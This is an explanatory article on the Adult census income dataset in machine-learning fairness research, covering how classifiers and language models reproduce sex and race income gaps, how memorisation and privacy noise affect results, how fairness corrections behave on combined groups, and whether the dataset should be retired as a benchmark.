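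In Adult, the merged non-white category has 6,319 people, and 15.8% of them have the high-income label. The rate is 12.6% for Black people and 28.3% for Asian people, who are counted in the disadvantaged group even though their rate is higher than white people's. Merging also makes the data look more equal. White people's rate is 13.6 points higher than Black people's but 10.4 points higher than the merged category's. With four groups by race and sex instead of ten, the largest ratio is between white men and non-white women, and ε falls from 1.76 to 1.45.

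*Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* finds that fairness researchers commonly exclude minorities when preparing data. Simson and colleagues show that such choices disproportionately affect minority groups and change both the fairness measures and the outcomes of model comparisons. They also criticize papers for describing these steps too vaguely for others to judge the results.

The routine removal of incomplete records affects some races more than others. It reduces Adult from 48,842 people to 45,222, removing 14% of the Asian people, 13% of those in the "Other" category, 10% of the Black people and 7% of the white people. Readers cannot see this difference if a paper states only that it used 45,222 records.

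## How classifiers and language models take up the skew

In Adult, about 11% of the women and 30% of the men have incomes above $50,000, and a classifier trained on the dataset learns from these unequal labels. Converting its probabilities into yes-or-no answers can make its predictions more unequal than the labels. This is easy to see in logistic regression, a standard method, because each prediction is a short sum.

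### One record through a logistic regression

A logistic regression multiplies each of a person's values by a weight and adds the results to a starting value. Columns that contain words first become sets of yes/no columns, one for each possible word. The table shows the calculation for the 28-year-old woman from Cuba in the dataset's fifth row, with invented weights and only some of the columns.

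| Column | Her value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | | −9.70 |
| Age | 28 | 0.03 per year | 0.84 |
| Education level | 13 | 0.35 per level | 4.55 |
| Weekly hours | 40 | 0.03 per hour | 1.20 |
| Lives with a civilian spouse | Yes | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Professional occupation | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Male | No | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Score | | | −0.61 |

The model converts the score into a probability:

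probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score of −0.61 gives a 35% probability of high income. The usual cut-off is 50%, or a score of zero, so the model predicts low income for her, which matches her label. A man with the same record would have a probability of 40% and get the same prediction. If she were unmarried, her probability would be 7%. To reach the cut-off while unmarried, she would need to have a doctorate, work 60 hours a week and be 32 years older.

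Training sets the weights so that the predicted probabilities fit the training labels as closely as possible, without regard to equality between groups. In Adult, 45% of people who live with a civilian spouse have the high-income label, compared with 5% of people who never married, so marriage gets a large weight.

### When predictions are more unequal than labels

A group with a lower base rate needs stronger evidence from the other columns to reach the cut-off. Men's base rate is 30%, so their odds of a high income start at 0.43 to 1, and the other columns must multiply them by 2.3 to reach even odds. Women's base rate is 11%, so their odds start at 0.12 to 1, and the columns must multiply them by about 8. If the evidence is equally strong for both sexes, a smaller share of women will reach the cut-off.

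In an invented example, a model sorts 1,000 men and 1,000 women into three types and correctly estimates each type's chance of a high income, regardless of sex.

| Chance of a high income | Men | Women | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 250 | 50 | High |
| 30% | 350 | 110 | Low |
| 5% | 400 | 840 | Low |
| Real high earners | 300 | 110 | |
| Predicted high | 250 | 50 | |

The gap grows only slightly, from 19 points in the labels to 20 in the predictions, but the disparate impact ratio falls from 0.37 to 0.20. The 33 high earners among the women with a 30% chance are counted in the labels but not in the predictions, because the model predicts "no" for everyone of that type. The true positive rate is 58% for men (175 of 300) and 32% for women (35 of 110), although the model makes the same prediction for a man and a woman of the same type.

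In *A survey of bias in Machine Learning*, Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2020) compared the share of high earners in the Adult data with the share their models predicted. In the data, the share among women was 0.36 times that among men, and the share among non-white people was 0.60 times that among white people. They trained a logistic regression, a decision tree, boosted trees and a neural network, using ten-fold cross-validation. For sex, the ratio was lower in the predictions of all four models than in the data. For race, it was lower for every model except the decision tree. All four identified low earners much more reliably than high earners, and this difference was greater among women.

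The researchers also checked whether the shortage of women in the file was responsible. They repeated the experiment with 16,192 randomly chosen men, to match the number of women, and got very similar results. This is expected, since removing men at random leaves the men's base rate unchanged.

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) give more exact figures in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, for which they trained three kinds of model on Adult many times. The table shows average results. The label shares in its first row are calculated from the error figures they published.

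| | Women, high income | Men, high income | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 11.4% | 31.7% | 20.3 | 0.36 |
| Logistic regression | 8.2% | 26.5% | 18.3 | 0.31 |
| Decision tree | 12.1% | 32.4% | 20.3 | 0.37 |
| Random forest | 9.8% | 29.8% | 20.0 | 0.33 |

Whether training amplified the skew depends on the measure. The logistic regression and the random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, both have a worse ratio than the labels, but no model has a wider gap in percentage points. The single decision tree stays close to the labels on both measures, unlike the tree that Besse and colleagues trained. They limited their tree to five questions in a row, so its final groups were large and everyone in a group got the same answer. A tree that keeps dividing people until its groups are tiny predicts "yes" about as often as it appears in the training labels, which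 may explain the difference.

### Why deleting the sex column changes little

Cooper and colleagues say their models do not use the sex attribute for learning, so the 18.3-point gap in the logistic regression arose without it.

Other columns contain much of the same information as the sex column. In the training rows, 14,761 of 32,561 people (45%) are listed as "Husband" or "Wife", which reveals their sex. Marital status is a weaker proxy. Guessing "man" for every row would be right 67% of the time, and guessing the more common sex within each marital status would raise this to about 72%.

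A model can reproduce the gap without inferring anyone's sex, though. In the invented regression, being male adds 0.20 to the score and being married adds 2.00. Since about 61% of the men are husbands and 15% of the women are wives, marriage raises the average man's score by 0.92 more than the average woman's. Deleting the sex column would remove the 0.20 but leave the 0.92 difference due to marriage.

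Besse and colleagues removed sex from the data and retrained their logistic regression, decision tree and boosted trees. They had already dropped the relationship column as redundant, so the models could not use "Husband" or "Wife" either. Accuracy and the disparate impact ratio both stayed almost the same. The researchers note that European data protection rules recommend this kind of removal, and conclude that it does little to prevent discrimination by an algorithm.

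They also examined "testing", a method that French courts have accepted as proof of discrimination since 2006. A tester submits two applications that differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex, and compares the answers. The equivalent for a classifier is to change the sex in a person's record and see whether the prediction changes. In the invented regression, this can change a woman's prediction only if her score is between −0.20 and 0, a narrow range that excludes the woman from Cuba.

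A company could even guarantee that its classifier passes a test that changes only the recorded sex. Besse and colleagues built a classifier that makes a prediction for each person as a man and as a woman, and returns the more favorable one. Changing the recorded sex never changes its outcome, yet the disparate impact ratio and the error rates were nearly the same as before. Such testing can catch an employer who treats identical applicants differently, but it has little power when applicants' other details differ systematically by sex.

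A newer paper, *Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026), divides the gap in true positive rates among the columns using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result. The method averages how much adding a column to each possible combination of the others changes the result. The table shows how much each of four Adult columns contributed to finding high earners of each sex.

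| Column | Men | Women | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.424 | −0.006 | 0.430 |
| Weekly hours | 0.257 | −0.023 | 0.281 |
| Education | 0.181 | 0.114 | 0.067 |
| Marital status | 0.185 | 0.481 | −0.296 |
| Total | 1.047 | 0.566 | 0.482 |

The totals are not ordinary true positive rates, because the men's exceeds 1, but the pattern is still informative. Age and working hours helped the model find high-earning men but were almost no use for finding high-earning women, whom it found mainly through marital status. Earlier work named marital status as the main source of the gap between the sexes, but here it narrows the gap, while age and hours widen it.

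This is plausible, since nearly two-thirds of the high-earning women in Adult are wives. A model that relies on marriage will find many of these wives and miss most of the other high-earning women. The test data had 501 high-earning women and 2,862 high-earning men, so the variance of the estimated true positive rate was 5.7 times as high for women as for men.

### Accuracy and the people a model misses

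Ding and colleagues trained a standard logistic regression on Adult. It was 85% accurate overall, 92.7% accurate for women and 91.4% accurate for Black people. They call this unusual, because models often perform worse on historically disadvantaged groups. Someone who looked only at accuracy might conclude that the model served women and Black people best.

Most of that accuracy requires no model. Predicting low income for everyone would be right for 76% of all people, 89% of women and 88% of Black people. The regression removes 37% of this rule's errors overall, about a third of its errors for women and less than 30% of those for Black people. The overall figures imply that the regression is about 81% accurate for men, compared with 70% for the rule. The regression therefore improves on the rule more for men than for women, although it is less accurate for men.

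The true positive rate is not inflated in this way. Ding and colleagues trained boosted trees on IPUMS Adult, with an overall accuracy of 86.4%. Among people who earned more than $50,000, the model correctly identified 58.0% of white people and 46.5% of Black people. If a bank used the model to decide who could afford a loan, it would wrongly turn away the high earners the model missed.

More data did not close this gap. Ding and colleagues trained the same kind of model on ACSIncome, their replacement dataset, which covers about 1.6 million people from 2018. The model correctly identified 66.5% of white high earners and 51.7% of Black ones, so the gap widened from 11.5 points to 14.8. The researchers contrast this with face recognition, where a larger and more varied set of photographs can push the error rate towards zero for everyone. The columns in a census file do not determine a person's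 income, so even the best possible model would make mistakes, and those mistakes are spread unevenly across groups when their base rates differ.

They cite a mathematical result that, when base rates differ, only a perfect model can be calibrated and also have equal error rates for both groups. A model is calibrated if its probabilities are right within each group, so that 30% of the women given a probability of 30% are high earners, and likewise for men. In the invented population above, the probabilities are exactly right for both sexes, but the true positive rates are 58% and 32%.

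Equal true positive rates may also be a sign of a poor model. Le Quy and colleagues trained a logistic regression on Adult that identified 32% of high-earning women and 30% of high-earning men, with a demographic parity gap of only 5.6 points. Its accuracy was 78.6%, less than four points higher than predicting a low income for everyone. The researchers used a single split of the data and presented the result as a baseline for later work, but anyone who started from it would find little unfairness to correct. Cooper and colleagues found a gap of 18.3 points with the same type of model, so the smaller gap in Le Quy and colleagues' results is probably due to how the columns were prepared. For instance, a regression cannot make full use of marital status if it is entered as arbitrary code numbers.

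### How much depends on chance in training

A model's predictions also depend on which rows it was trained on. To study this, Cooper and colleagues drew 101 random samples, with replacement, from the training rows, trained a model on each and compared the 101 predictions for each person in the test data. They did this for ten different splits of the data into training and test rows.

Their measure, self-consistency, is the chance that two of these models agree about a person:

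self-consistency = 1 − 2 × B₀ × B₁ / (B × (B − 1))

Here B is the number of models, B₀ the number that predict low income and B₁ the number that predict high income. If all 101 models agree, the value is 1. If 90 predict low and 11 predict high, it is 0.80. An even split gives about 0.5, and whether that person gets a loan then depends on which model the bank happened to train.

As a remedy, the researchers take a majority vote of the models and withhold the prediction when self-consistency is below a chosen level, 0.75 in their main experiments. With 101 models, they do this when at least 15 differ from the majority. In a second version, each vote comes from a group of 51 models, which makes the votes steadier and leaves fewer people without a prediction.

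On most of the fairness datasets they tried, the differences in error rates between groups became small before any fairness correction. They conclude that much of the unfairness reported in the literature comes from comparing a few individual models, whose results vary widely, and that corrections are often unnecessary. They name Adult as one of two exceptions. The table shows results for their random forests on Adult, with the last two columns recalculated from the published figures.

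| | Women given no prediction | Men given no prediction | Parity gap in points | High-earning women missed | High-earning men missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single models | None | None | 20.0 | 46% | 37% |
| Voting | 11.2% | 28.4% | 17.1 | 46% | 29% |
| Voting by groups of models | 2.0% | 5.4% | 19.0 | 45% | 35% |

Voting reduced the total error from 17% to 8%, partly because it made no predictions for the hardest cases, where the error would have been nearly 40%. The demographic parity gap barely changed. For logistic regression, which varies much less from one training run to the next, voting withheld predictions for only 1.8% of women and 4.4% of men, and the gap fell from 18.3 to 17.8 points. Random variation in training therefore explains little of the sex gap in Adult.

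The recalculation was necessary because the published "false negative rates" seem to be shares of the whole group, not of its high earners. In every row of the table, the false negative and false positive rates add up to the total error. For single random forests, the published false negative rates are 5.3% for women and 11.6% for men. But only 11.4% of women are high earners, so the models missed 46% of them, a larger share than they missed among high-earning men. In the published figures, voting narrows the gap between the sexes from 6.3 points to 4.1, but among people who receive a prediction, the gap in true positive rates grows from about 10 points to 17.

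The same problem greatly weakens the wider claim that most benchmarks are close to fair. For COMPAS, the file of Florida defendants, the published false negative rates for single logistic regressions are 18.3% for non-white people and 20.7% for white people, which looks close to fair. As shares of the people who did reoffend, they would be 37% and 53%. The problem does not affect Cooper and colleagues' finding that individual predictions vary from run to run, because self-consistency is calculated without the labels. That finding is a good reason to distrust a fairness comparison based on one or two models.

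### Language models given Adult rows as text

A large language model can classify a row of Adult without training on the dataset. A researcher turns the row into a few sentences, such as "This person is 28, has a bachelor's degree and works 40 hours a week", and asks the model whether the person earns more than $50,000. This is called zero-shot classification, or few-shot if the prompt includes some labelled rows.

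*Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML* (2023) tested GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on Adult. Without examples in the prompt, its true positive rates for men and women differed by 48 points. The gaps for a random forest and a neural network trained on the data were significantly smaller. Cooper and colleagues found a corresponding gap of about 10 points for random forests. Labelled examples in the prompt and further training on Adult each moderately reduced GPT-3.5's gaps, but they remained larger than those of the conventional models. Reversing the labels in the examples reduced the gaps more.

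A gap that exists before the model is given any labelled examples must come from its earlier training text. The paper attributes it to social bias and stereotypes in that text. In Adult, the income label may also contribute, since a wife's label probably reflects the couple's joint income. A language model that estimates a married woman's own pay from her job would often predict less than $50,000, and would be marked wrong even if that estimate were correct. The label is at most part of the cause, because it cannot explain why GPT-3.5 also had larger gaps than the conventional models on COMPAS.

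GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and later studies have focused on whether instructions can change the results. Chhikara, Vedula and colleagues report in *Few-Shot Fairness* (2024, revised 2026) that earlier attempts to instruct models to be fair largely failed to reduce differences between groups. One reason is that a prompt usually describes one person at a time, so the model cannot take into account how many women it has already classified as earning more than $50,000.

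The FABLE method puts several people's records in the same prompt, along with their sex or race and a definition of fairness to follow. Since a model's answer can depend on the order of the records, the method repeats each batch in several random orders and takes a vote. The tests covered three language models and three tabular datasets, with and without examples and with and without a step in which the model reviews its own answers. Fairness improved substantially in these tests when the prompt included both the demographic information and the fairness definition.

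Their test is lenient for Adult, however. A batch passes if one group's share of high predictions exceeds the other's by no more than 20 percentage points. The gap in Adult's labels is 19 points, so a model that reproduced them would pass on average. The printed formula also omits the absolute value, so a batch would pass however strongly it favoured the second group.

The paper also shows that the standard of fairness a model applies can depend on the question. When the researchers asked GPT-5 what share of police stops in New York should involve Black people, it answered with their share of the population, which is demographic parity. When they asked about fair recruitment, it answered that a protected attribute should have no causal influence on the decision. In Adult, demographic parity would require the same share of women as of men to be above the $50,000 line. Applying the causal standard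 would require deciding whether the influence of sex through marriage counts.

### Memorised rows and synthetic copies

Many copies of Adult have been online since 1996, so a language model's training data may include the test rows. Sebastian Bordt and colleagues developed tests for this in *Elephants Never Forget* (2024), one of which gives a model several consecutive rows of a file and checks whether it reproduces the next row exactly. They found that language models had memorised many popular tabular datasets word for word, and that the models did better on datasets in their training data than on datasets published afterwards. Accuracy on a dataset used in training can therefore overstate how well a model would do on new people.

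Memorisation would also affect the fairness measures. A model that had memorised every label would have a true positive rate of 100% for both sexes and a parity gap of 19 points, the same as in the data. GPT-3.5's true positive rates differed by 48 points between the sexes, which shows that it was not mainly reproducing memorised labels. A newer model that had memorised more of the file could have a much smaller gap in true positive rates without being any fairer to people outside the file.

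Ordinary classifiers can memorise their training rows as well, and some groups may be more exposed than others. Naidu (2026), in *Privacy Cost as Equity Input*, measures this exposure by the overfitting gap, the difference between a model's accuracy on a group's training rows and its accuracy on new people from the group. A large gap makes it easier for an attacker to tell whether a particular person was in the training data. Naidu divides each group's share of favourable predictions by its gap and calls a model equitable if the result is the same for every group. A group with 20% favourable predictions and a gap of 2 points scores 10. A group with 10% and a gap of half a point scores 20, so it counts as better off although it receives favourable predictions at half the rate.

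Naidu trained classifiers on Adult with differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit what the model can reveal about any one person. Smaller values of the parameter ε mean more noise. Over 50 training runs, the demographic parity gap by race was smallest at ε of 5 and 10, but by Naidu's ratio, the model with no added noise was the most equitable. The ratio has a practical weakness because it divides by the overfitting gap, which is often close to zero. Naidu sets a minimum for this gap, and at the strongest privacy setting, ε = 0.1, the result depends almost entirely on that minimum.

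Some researchers replace the real records with a synthetic copy of Adult, a file of invented people generated by a model of the real ones. A faithful copy has the same skew, because a generator that reproduces the links between sex and marriage and between marriage and income also reproduces the income gap. It also has Becker's missing wives and the joint-income label. Copies that protect privacy can distort the smallest groups. A simple method counts the people with each combination of values, adds noise to the counts and generates people to match. At ε = 0.1, the standard deviation of the usual noise is about 14 people. Of the 11,883 white women, 1,455 are high earners, and the noise would typically shift their rate by a tenth of a point. Only nine of the 126 women of "Other" race are high earners, and their rate of 7% would typically shift by about ten points in either direction. Depending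 on the random noise, a classifier trained on such a copy could learn that these women are almost never high earners, or that they are high earners as often as white men.

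## What fairness corrections do to the combined groups

A logistic regression trained on Adult predicts high income for about 8% of women and 27% of men. Fairness corrections can bring these shares together, usually with a small loss of accuracy, but they protect only the groups a researcher specifies. In most papers on Adult, those groups are women and men, or white and non-white people. A correction for either pair can leave Black women no better off.

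### Learned fair representations

Zemel and colleagues correct the data before training by describing each person as a mixture of prototypes, with the largest shares going to the most similar prototypes. Each prototype has its own chance of a high income, and the person's predicted chance is the average of these, weighted by the shares. Suppose the 28-year-old woman from Cuba has shares of 20%, 50% and 30% in three prototypes whose chances are 90%, 30% and 5%. Her predicted chance is 0.2 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% + 0.3 × 5%, or 34.5%.

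Training adjusts the prototypes to make the sum of three penalties as small as possible. With the default weights in AIF360, the IBM toolkit, the sum is

0.01 × (error in reconstructing the original columns) + 1 × (error in predicting the label) + 50 × (difference between the groups' average shares)

If women and men have the same average share in every prototype, they also have the same average predicted chance, but a cut-off can still select them at different rates. If every woman had a 25% chance, while a third of the men had 65% and the rest 5%, both averages would be 25%, but a 50% cut-off would select a third of the men and no women.

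A gap that is small in training can also grow when the method is applied to new people. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested six more recent representation methods on Adult and two other datasets. On Adult, the researchers set limits of 4 to 16 points on the parity gap between the sexes. Four of the six methods could meet their limits on the validation data, which researchers use to choose settings, but often exceeded them on the test data. The paper proposes a method that reserves a tenth of the training data and trains a second model to predict people's sex from the new representation. The method releases the representation only if a statistical test on the reserved data shows that the gap should stay within the limit, and otherwise returns no solution. It stayed within the limit in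 at least 90% of trials.

*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* proves that such methods have a minimum combined error when base rates differ. In Adult's complete records, 11.4% of women and 31.2% of men have the high-income label. If a model predicts high income for the same share of both sexes, its error rates for women and men must add up to at least the difference, 19.8%. An ordinary logistic regression misclassifies 7% of the women and 19% of the men, which adds up to 26%. The minimum therefore does not force a typical model to lose accuracy to achieve parity.

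### The reductions method

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, leave the data alone and change the cost of each mistake during training. Their method works with any learning program that accepts different costs for different people:

1. Train a classifier with a cost of 1 for every mistake.
2. Measure how far each group's share of high predictions is from the overall share.
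3. Change the costs to counter the gaps, most strongly for the largest. On Adult, predicting high income becomes more expensive for men and cheaper for women.
4. Train a new classifier with the new costs, and repeat.
5. Stop when neither new costs nor a new classifier could improve the result by more than a set amount.

The finished model keeps all the classifiers and picks one at random for each prediction, so the same person could get different results if assessed twice. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) notes that the original method handles only yes/no predictions and typically enforces one fairness definition at a time.

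The changes in penalty must balance across the file. Women are 32.5% of the complete records, so if predicting high income for a man adds 0.10 to the penalty, predicting it for a woman subtracts 0.21. The lowest total penalty then comes from predicting high income for men whose chance of it is above 55% and for women whose chance is above 40%.

A classifier that isn't given people's sex has to apply an average of the two cost changes. If it used only marital status, the cut-off would be 53% for people who live with a civilian spouse, because only 11% of them are women. It would be 48% for people who never married and 42% for widowed people. The correction would therefore raise the cut-off for wives and lower it for widowers, although its aim was to help women.

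Agarwal and colleagues gave their classifiers access to sex, which avoids this problem. They trained logistic regressions and boosted trees on three-quarters of the records in Adult and three other datasets. Almost all the corrections they compared removed much or all of the gap with little effect on accuracy, except on a Dutch census file, where accuracy fell more. The reductions method did at least as well as the alternatives, within statistical uncertainty. The researchers also ran it on Adult with four groups, formed by sex and by white or non-white race.

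The method's guarantee is weaker for small groups, because the possible gap on new data shrinks with the square root of a group's size. In the complete records, the guarantee is about 15 times looser for the 126 women of "Other" race than for the 27,020 white men.

### Separate cut-offs for women and men

After training a model, a user can apply Hardt and colleagues' separate cut-offs, a method that *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) calls threshold optimisation.

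In the invented population of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, each person has a 70%, 30% or 5% chance of a high income. A 50% cut-off selects only the 250 men and 50 women with a 70% chance.

To select equal shares of men and women, the method can lower the women's cut-off to 30%, which adds 110 women, and keep 160 of the 250 men by lottery. To equalize true positive rates, it can leave the men's selections unchanged and add 97 of those 110 women by lottery.

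| | No correction | Equal shares | Equal true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men predicted high | 250 | 160 | 250 |
| Women predicted high | 50 | 160 | 147 |
| High-earning men identified | 58% | 37% | 58% |
| High-earning women identified | 32% | 62% | 58% |
| Accuracy | 85.5% | 81.5% | 83.6% |

Selecting equal shares of men and women reverses the gap in true positive rates, so the model misses a larger share of high-earning men than of high-earning women. It also lowers accuracy by 4 points, because each changed prediction goes from a 70% chance of being right to a 30% chance. A real model gives many people a chance of high income near 50%, and changing those predictions barely affects accuracy, so parity usually reduces it by less than this on Adult.

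Keeping the 50 women and cutting the men to 50 would also close the gap with the same accuracy, 81.5%, but it would not help any women.

In tests by Agarwal and colleagues, separate cut-offs left gaps statistically indistinguishable from zero, but sometimes produced more errors than the reductions method. The cut-offs also require the user to know each person's sex at the time of the decision, and using that information may be illegal. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from using different cut-off scores by sex or race on employment tests.

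### The same corrections at other income thresholds

Ding and colleagues also applied all three corrections to their boosted trees on IPUMS Adult, at each income threshold they tried. Demographic parity and equal opportunity each reduced accuracy significantly more with a threshold near $25,000 than with one near $50,000.

One likely reason parity lowers accuracy more when the income cutoff is near the median is that the gap between groups' labels is widest there, so a correction must change more predictions. Another is that predicting low income for everyone always gives perfect parity. At a $50,000 cutoff, this would lower the boosted trees' accuracy by only about 10 points, so parity never has to lower it by more than that. At a cutoff near the median, the same rule is right only half the time.

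When the reductions method enforced demographic parity, the equal opportunity gap grew steadily as the threshold rose. This is plausible, since the groups' base rates differ by a larger factor at higher thresholds. A model that selects the same share of each group will tend to find a larger fraction of the high earners in the group where they are rarer.

A ranking of fairness corrections on Adult therefore applies only to the $50,000 threshold, where parity requires an unusually small loss of accuracy. Two methods that look equally good at $50,000 could differ considerably at $25,000.

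### Fair by sex and by race, unfair to Black women

The next table uses the real numbers of Black and white people in Adult's complete records, with invented predictions.

| | Men predicted high | Women predicted high | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 5,091 of 27,020 (18.8%) | 2,689 of 11,883 (22.6%) | 20.0% |
| Black | 742 of 2,144 (34.6%) | 104 of 2,084 (5.0%) | 20.0% |
| Both races | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

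This model has no demographic parity gap by sex or by race, but it predicts high income for Black men seven times as often as for Black women. A correction that compared only women with men, or only Black people with white people, would leave its predictions unchanged.

The white groups are so large that small shifts in their rates offset large ones in the Black groups. Black women and white men each have 313 fewer high predictions than a 20% rate would give them, while Black men and white women each have 313 more. The shortfall is 15 percentage points for Black women and 1 point for white men. The size-weighted measure of subgroup fairness depends on the number of people affected, so all four groups have the same violation, 0.0073, and the model would pass a limit of 0.01.

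### How correcting one attribute affects another

Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, measured how often correcting for one protected attribute makes a model less fair on another. They applied 11 corrections to Adult and four other datasets, using four kinds of model and three fairness measures, and averaged each result over 20 random splits. Overall, fairness on the other attribute got worse in 57.5% of cases. On Adult, correcting for sex widened the race gap in 44.7% of cases, and correcting for race widened the sex gap in 56.8%.

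Correcting for one attribute can widen the gap in another, and reject option classification is one of the worst methods for this. It changes uncertain predictions to favour the disadvantaged group. White women and non-white men often fall in the uncertain range, since each belongs to one advantaged and one disadvantaged group. When the method corrects for sex, it gives white women more high-income predictions and non-white men fewer, which widens the race gap.

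The side effect tended to be less common in datasets where the two advantages were more strongly correlated. Of the five datasets, Adult has the strongest correlation between being male and being white, at 0.10. Part of this correlation may come from the missing wives, so side effects may be more common in data that include them. The pattern is loose, though, since COMPAS has both a weaker correlation and fewer side effects than Adult.

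The researchers also corrected for sex and race together, and measured the gap between the best-off and worst-off of the four combined groups. Reweighting narrowed this gap in 90% of cases. It gives each person in the training data a weight so that every group has the same share of high-income labels in the weighted data. In Adult's complete records, 214 non-white women have the high-income label. At the overall rate, 697 would have it, so each of the 214 counts as 3.3 people. Each white man with the label counts as 0.77.

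Reweighting lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points on average across the five datasets. A method based on Hardt and colleagues' work narrowed the gap in 85% of cases and lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, while reject option classification narrowed the gap in only 6.7% of cases. Agarwal and colleagues found that reweighting often left a substantial gap. The weights balance the labels across groups, but a model can still learn that married people earn more, and most of the married people in Adult are men.

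Accuracy did not reflect all the damage from correcting for two attributes instead of one. Across all the methods, the loss in accuracy rose from 2.1% to 2.4%, while the loss in F1 score, calculated here to give high and low earners equal weight, roughly doubled from 0.8% to 1.7%.

Chen and colleagues compared each correction with a simple alternative that replaces a growing share of the model's predictions with the more common answer. The corrections outperformed this alternative in 52% of cases on average, and in 18% they made both fairness and performance worse. Good results were rarer on datasets with unbalanced labels, such as Adult. This is compatible with the finding that parity can be reached at the $50,000 threshold with little loss of accuracy. When most people have low incomes, predicting a low income more often also reduces accuracy only slightly, so the simple alternative is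 hard to beat.

### Searching for the worst-treated group

With many protected attributes, researchers cannot list every combined group in advance. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017), in which Michael Kearns and colleagues introduced subgroup fairness, uses two programs that take turns. The "learner" trains a classifier. The "auditor" then searches the groups that can be defined using only the protected columns for the one with the largest gap, weighted by group size. The learner retrains with a larger penalty for treating that group unequally, and the two repeat these steps until no group's weighted gap exceeds the limit.

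The faster of the paper's two algorithms has each program respond to the average of the other's earlier choices, so the learner still accounts for earlier groups when it corrects for a new one. The other algorithm adds random noise to the learner's choices, which gives strong theoretical guarantees but makes each step slower. On Communities and Crime, a dataset with 18 protected attributes, the faster algorithm approximately equalized false positive rates across all groups that a simple linear rule could define.

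The auditor uses quick regression methods and can miss the most unfair group. Němeček and colleagues searched instead with mixed-integer optimization, which can find the best solution to problems with yes/no choices, given enough time. They found notably larger violations than the auditor did, so a model that passes the auditor's check may still exceed the limit.

They also train classifiers this way. The solver produces a classifier, a search finds the group the classifier treats worst, and the solver adds a limit for that group if necessary and tries again. They tested the method on 2018 California census data, not on Adult. For predicting income, four protected attributes produced 1,229 groups, but only about four needed limits. For public health insurance, 12 attributes produced 56 million groups, and about 10 limits were enough.

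The loss of accuracy was modest and in some tasks negligible. On new data, violations were mostly less than 1.5 times the limit, which was 0.01 in four of the five tasks. Training is slow, and the researchers allowed four hours for models trained on 10,000 records.

### Tests on Adult's combined groups in 2026

*MIFair* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty during training for the information that a prediction gives about a person's group. On Adult, it combines sex, race and relationship, each reduced to two values, into eight groups. With a moderate penalty, the demographic parity gap between any two groups fell to 20 points or less. Bringing the gaps in true positive rate within the same limit took a penalty about 80 times as strong, and the results were weaker for non-white groups, which have few high earners to learn from. A 20-point limit is lenient, as it is in the FABLE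 tests of language models.

Combining the relationship values into "in family" and "not in family" also puts husbands in the same category as children who live with their parents. That category then contains many of the people most likely to have the high-income label and many of the least likely.

A separate test used 20 groups defined by sex and race, following the code of a rival method from 2020. Adult's two sexes and five races make only 10 combinations, and the paper does not explain the difference. The gap in the table is the sum of the absolute differences between each group's share of high predictions and the overall share.

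| Strength of correction | MIFair: accuracy | MIFair: summed gap | Rival: accuracy | Rival: summed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | 1.10 | 84.6% | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 83.4% | 0.61 | 76.0% | 0.02 |
| 0.75 | 82.7% | 0.54 | 67.6% | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 78.8% | 0.19 | 60.2% | 0.08 |

MIFair nearly halved the gap while lowering accuracy by about one point, but removing most of the gap lowered accuracy by almost six points. The rival method came much closer to parity, but it was no more accurate than predicting low income for everyone, and at the stronger settings it was less accurate.

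*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* tests the most groups on Adult, about 228. Its method, SAFER, lowered the average significant excess in true positive rates from 0.020 to 0.010, while the reductions method raised it to 0.034 even at its best setting. The reductions method also ranked people less accurately, scoring a randomly chosen high earner above a randomly chosen low earner 74% of the time, compared with 88% for SAFER. The two methods used different kinds of neural network, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the result fits the weak guarantee that the reductions method gives small groups.

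### Whether parity on Adult matters outside it

A reasonable objection to all these experiments is that nobody in Adult applied for a loan or a job. Predicting high income for a woman does not raise her pay, and a bank that relied on an inflated prediction could lend her more than she can repay.

The missing wives strengthen the objection. In the training rows, 24.1% of people have the high-income label. To predict high income for the same share of women, a model would have to select 2,594 of the 10,771. Only 1,568 of the women are wives, so even a model that selected every wife would need more than 1,000 other women, and only 434 of the women who aren't wives have the label. In a survey that included all the wives, the correction would affect different people and would probably cause a different number of errors.

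The results are more useful as tests of the methods. If a correction breaks its own fairness limit on new records from the same file, or widens the race gap while closing the sex gap, there is good reason to distrust it elsewhere, where the data may be messier and the groups smaller. Success on Adult is much weaker evidence that a correction will work elsewhere, because the small loss of accuracy from enforcing parity does not carry over even to a $25,000 threshold in the same survey.

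## Whether the data should be used for income prediction

Researchers use Adult to test algorithms, to study discrimination and, sometimes, to show how a company might estimate the incomes of real people. A defect can be harmless in one of these uses and serious in another. For example, the income label often reflects a couple's joint income. This may not spoil a comparison of two fairness corrections, because both are tested on the same label. It matters much more in a study of women's pay, and a lender who relied on the label could misjudge what a customer can afford.

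### The case for retiring it as a test

In *Retiring Adult*, Ding and colleagues call the file's age, limited documentation and outdated codes obvious problems. They consider the $50,000 threshold a less obvious but significant problem, since their results changed when they moved it. Because the documentation is limited, researchers still disagree about whose income the label records, thirty years after the data was donated.

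Fabris and colleagues call the task contrived because predicting income from a person's social and economic circumstances has little social use. They consider COMPAS and German Credit realistic in this respect, since courts do assess the risk of reoffending and banks do assess borrowers. They also describe sources of noise in Adult, including people's tendency to under-report their income in household surveys and the Census Bureau's cap on capital gains at $99,999, which was meant to prevent the richest respondents from being identified. They advise scepticism towards any broad claim about the real world from experiments on these three datasets.

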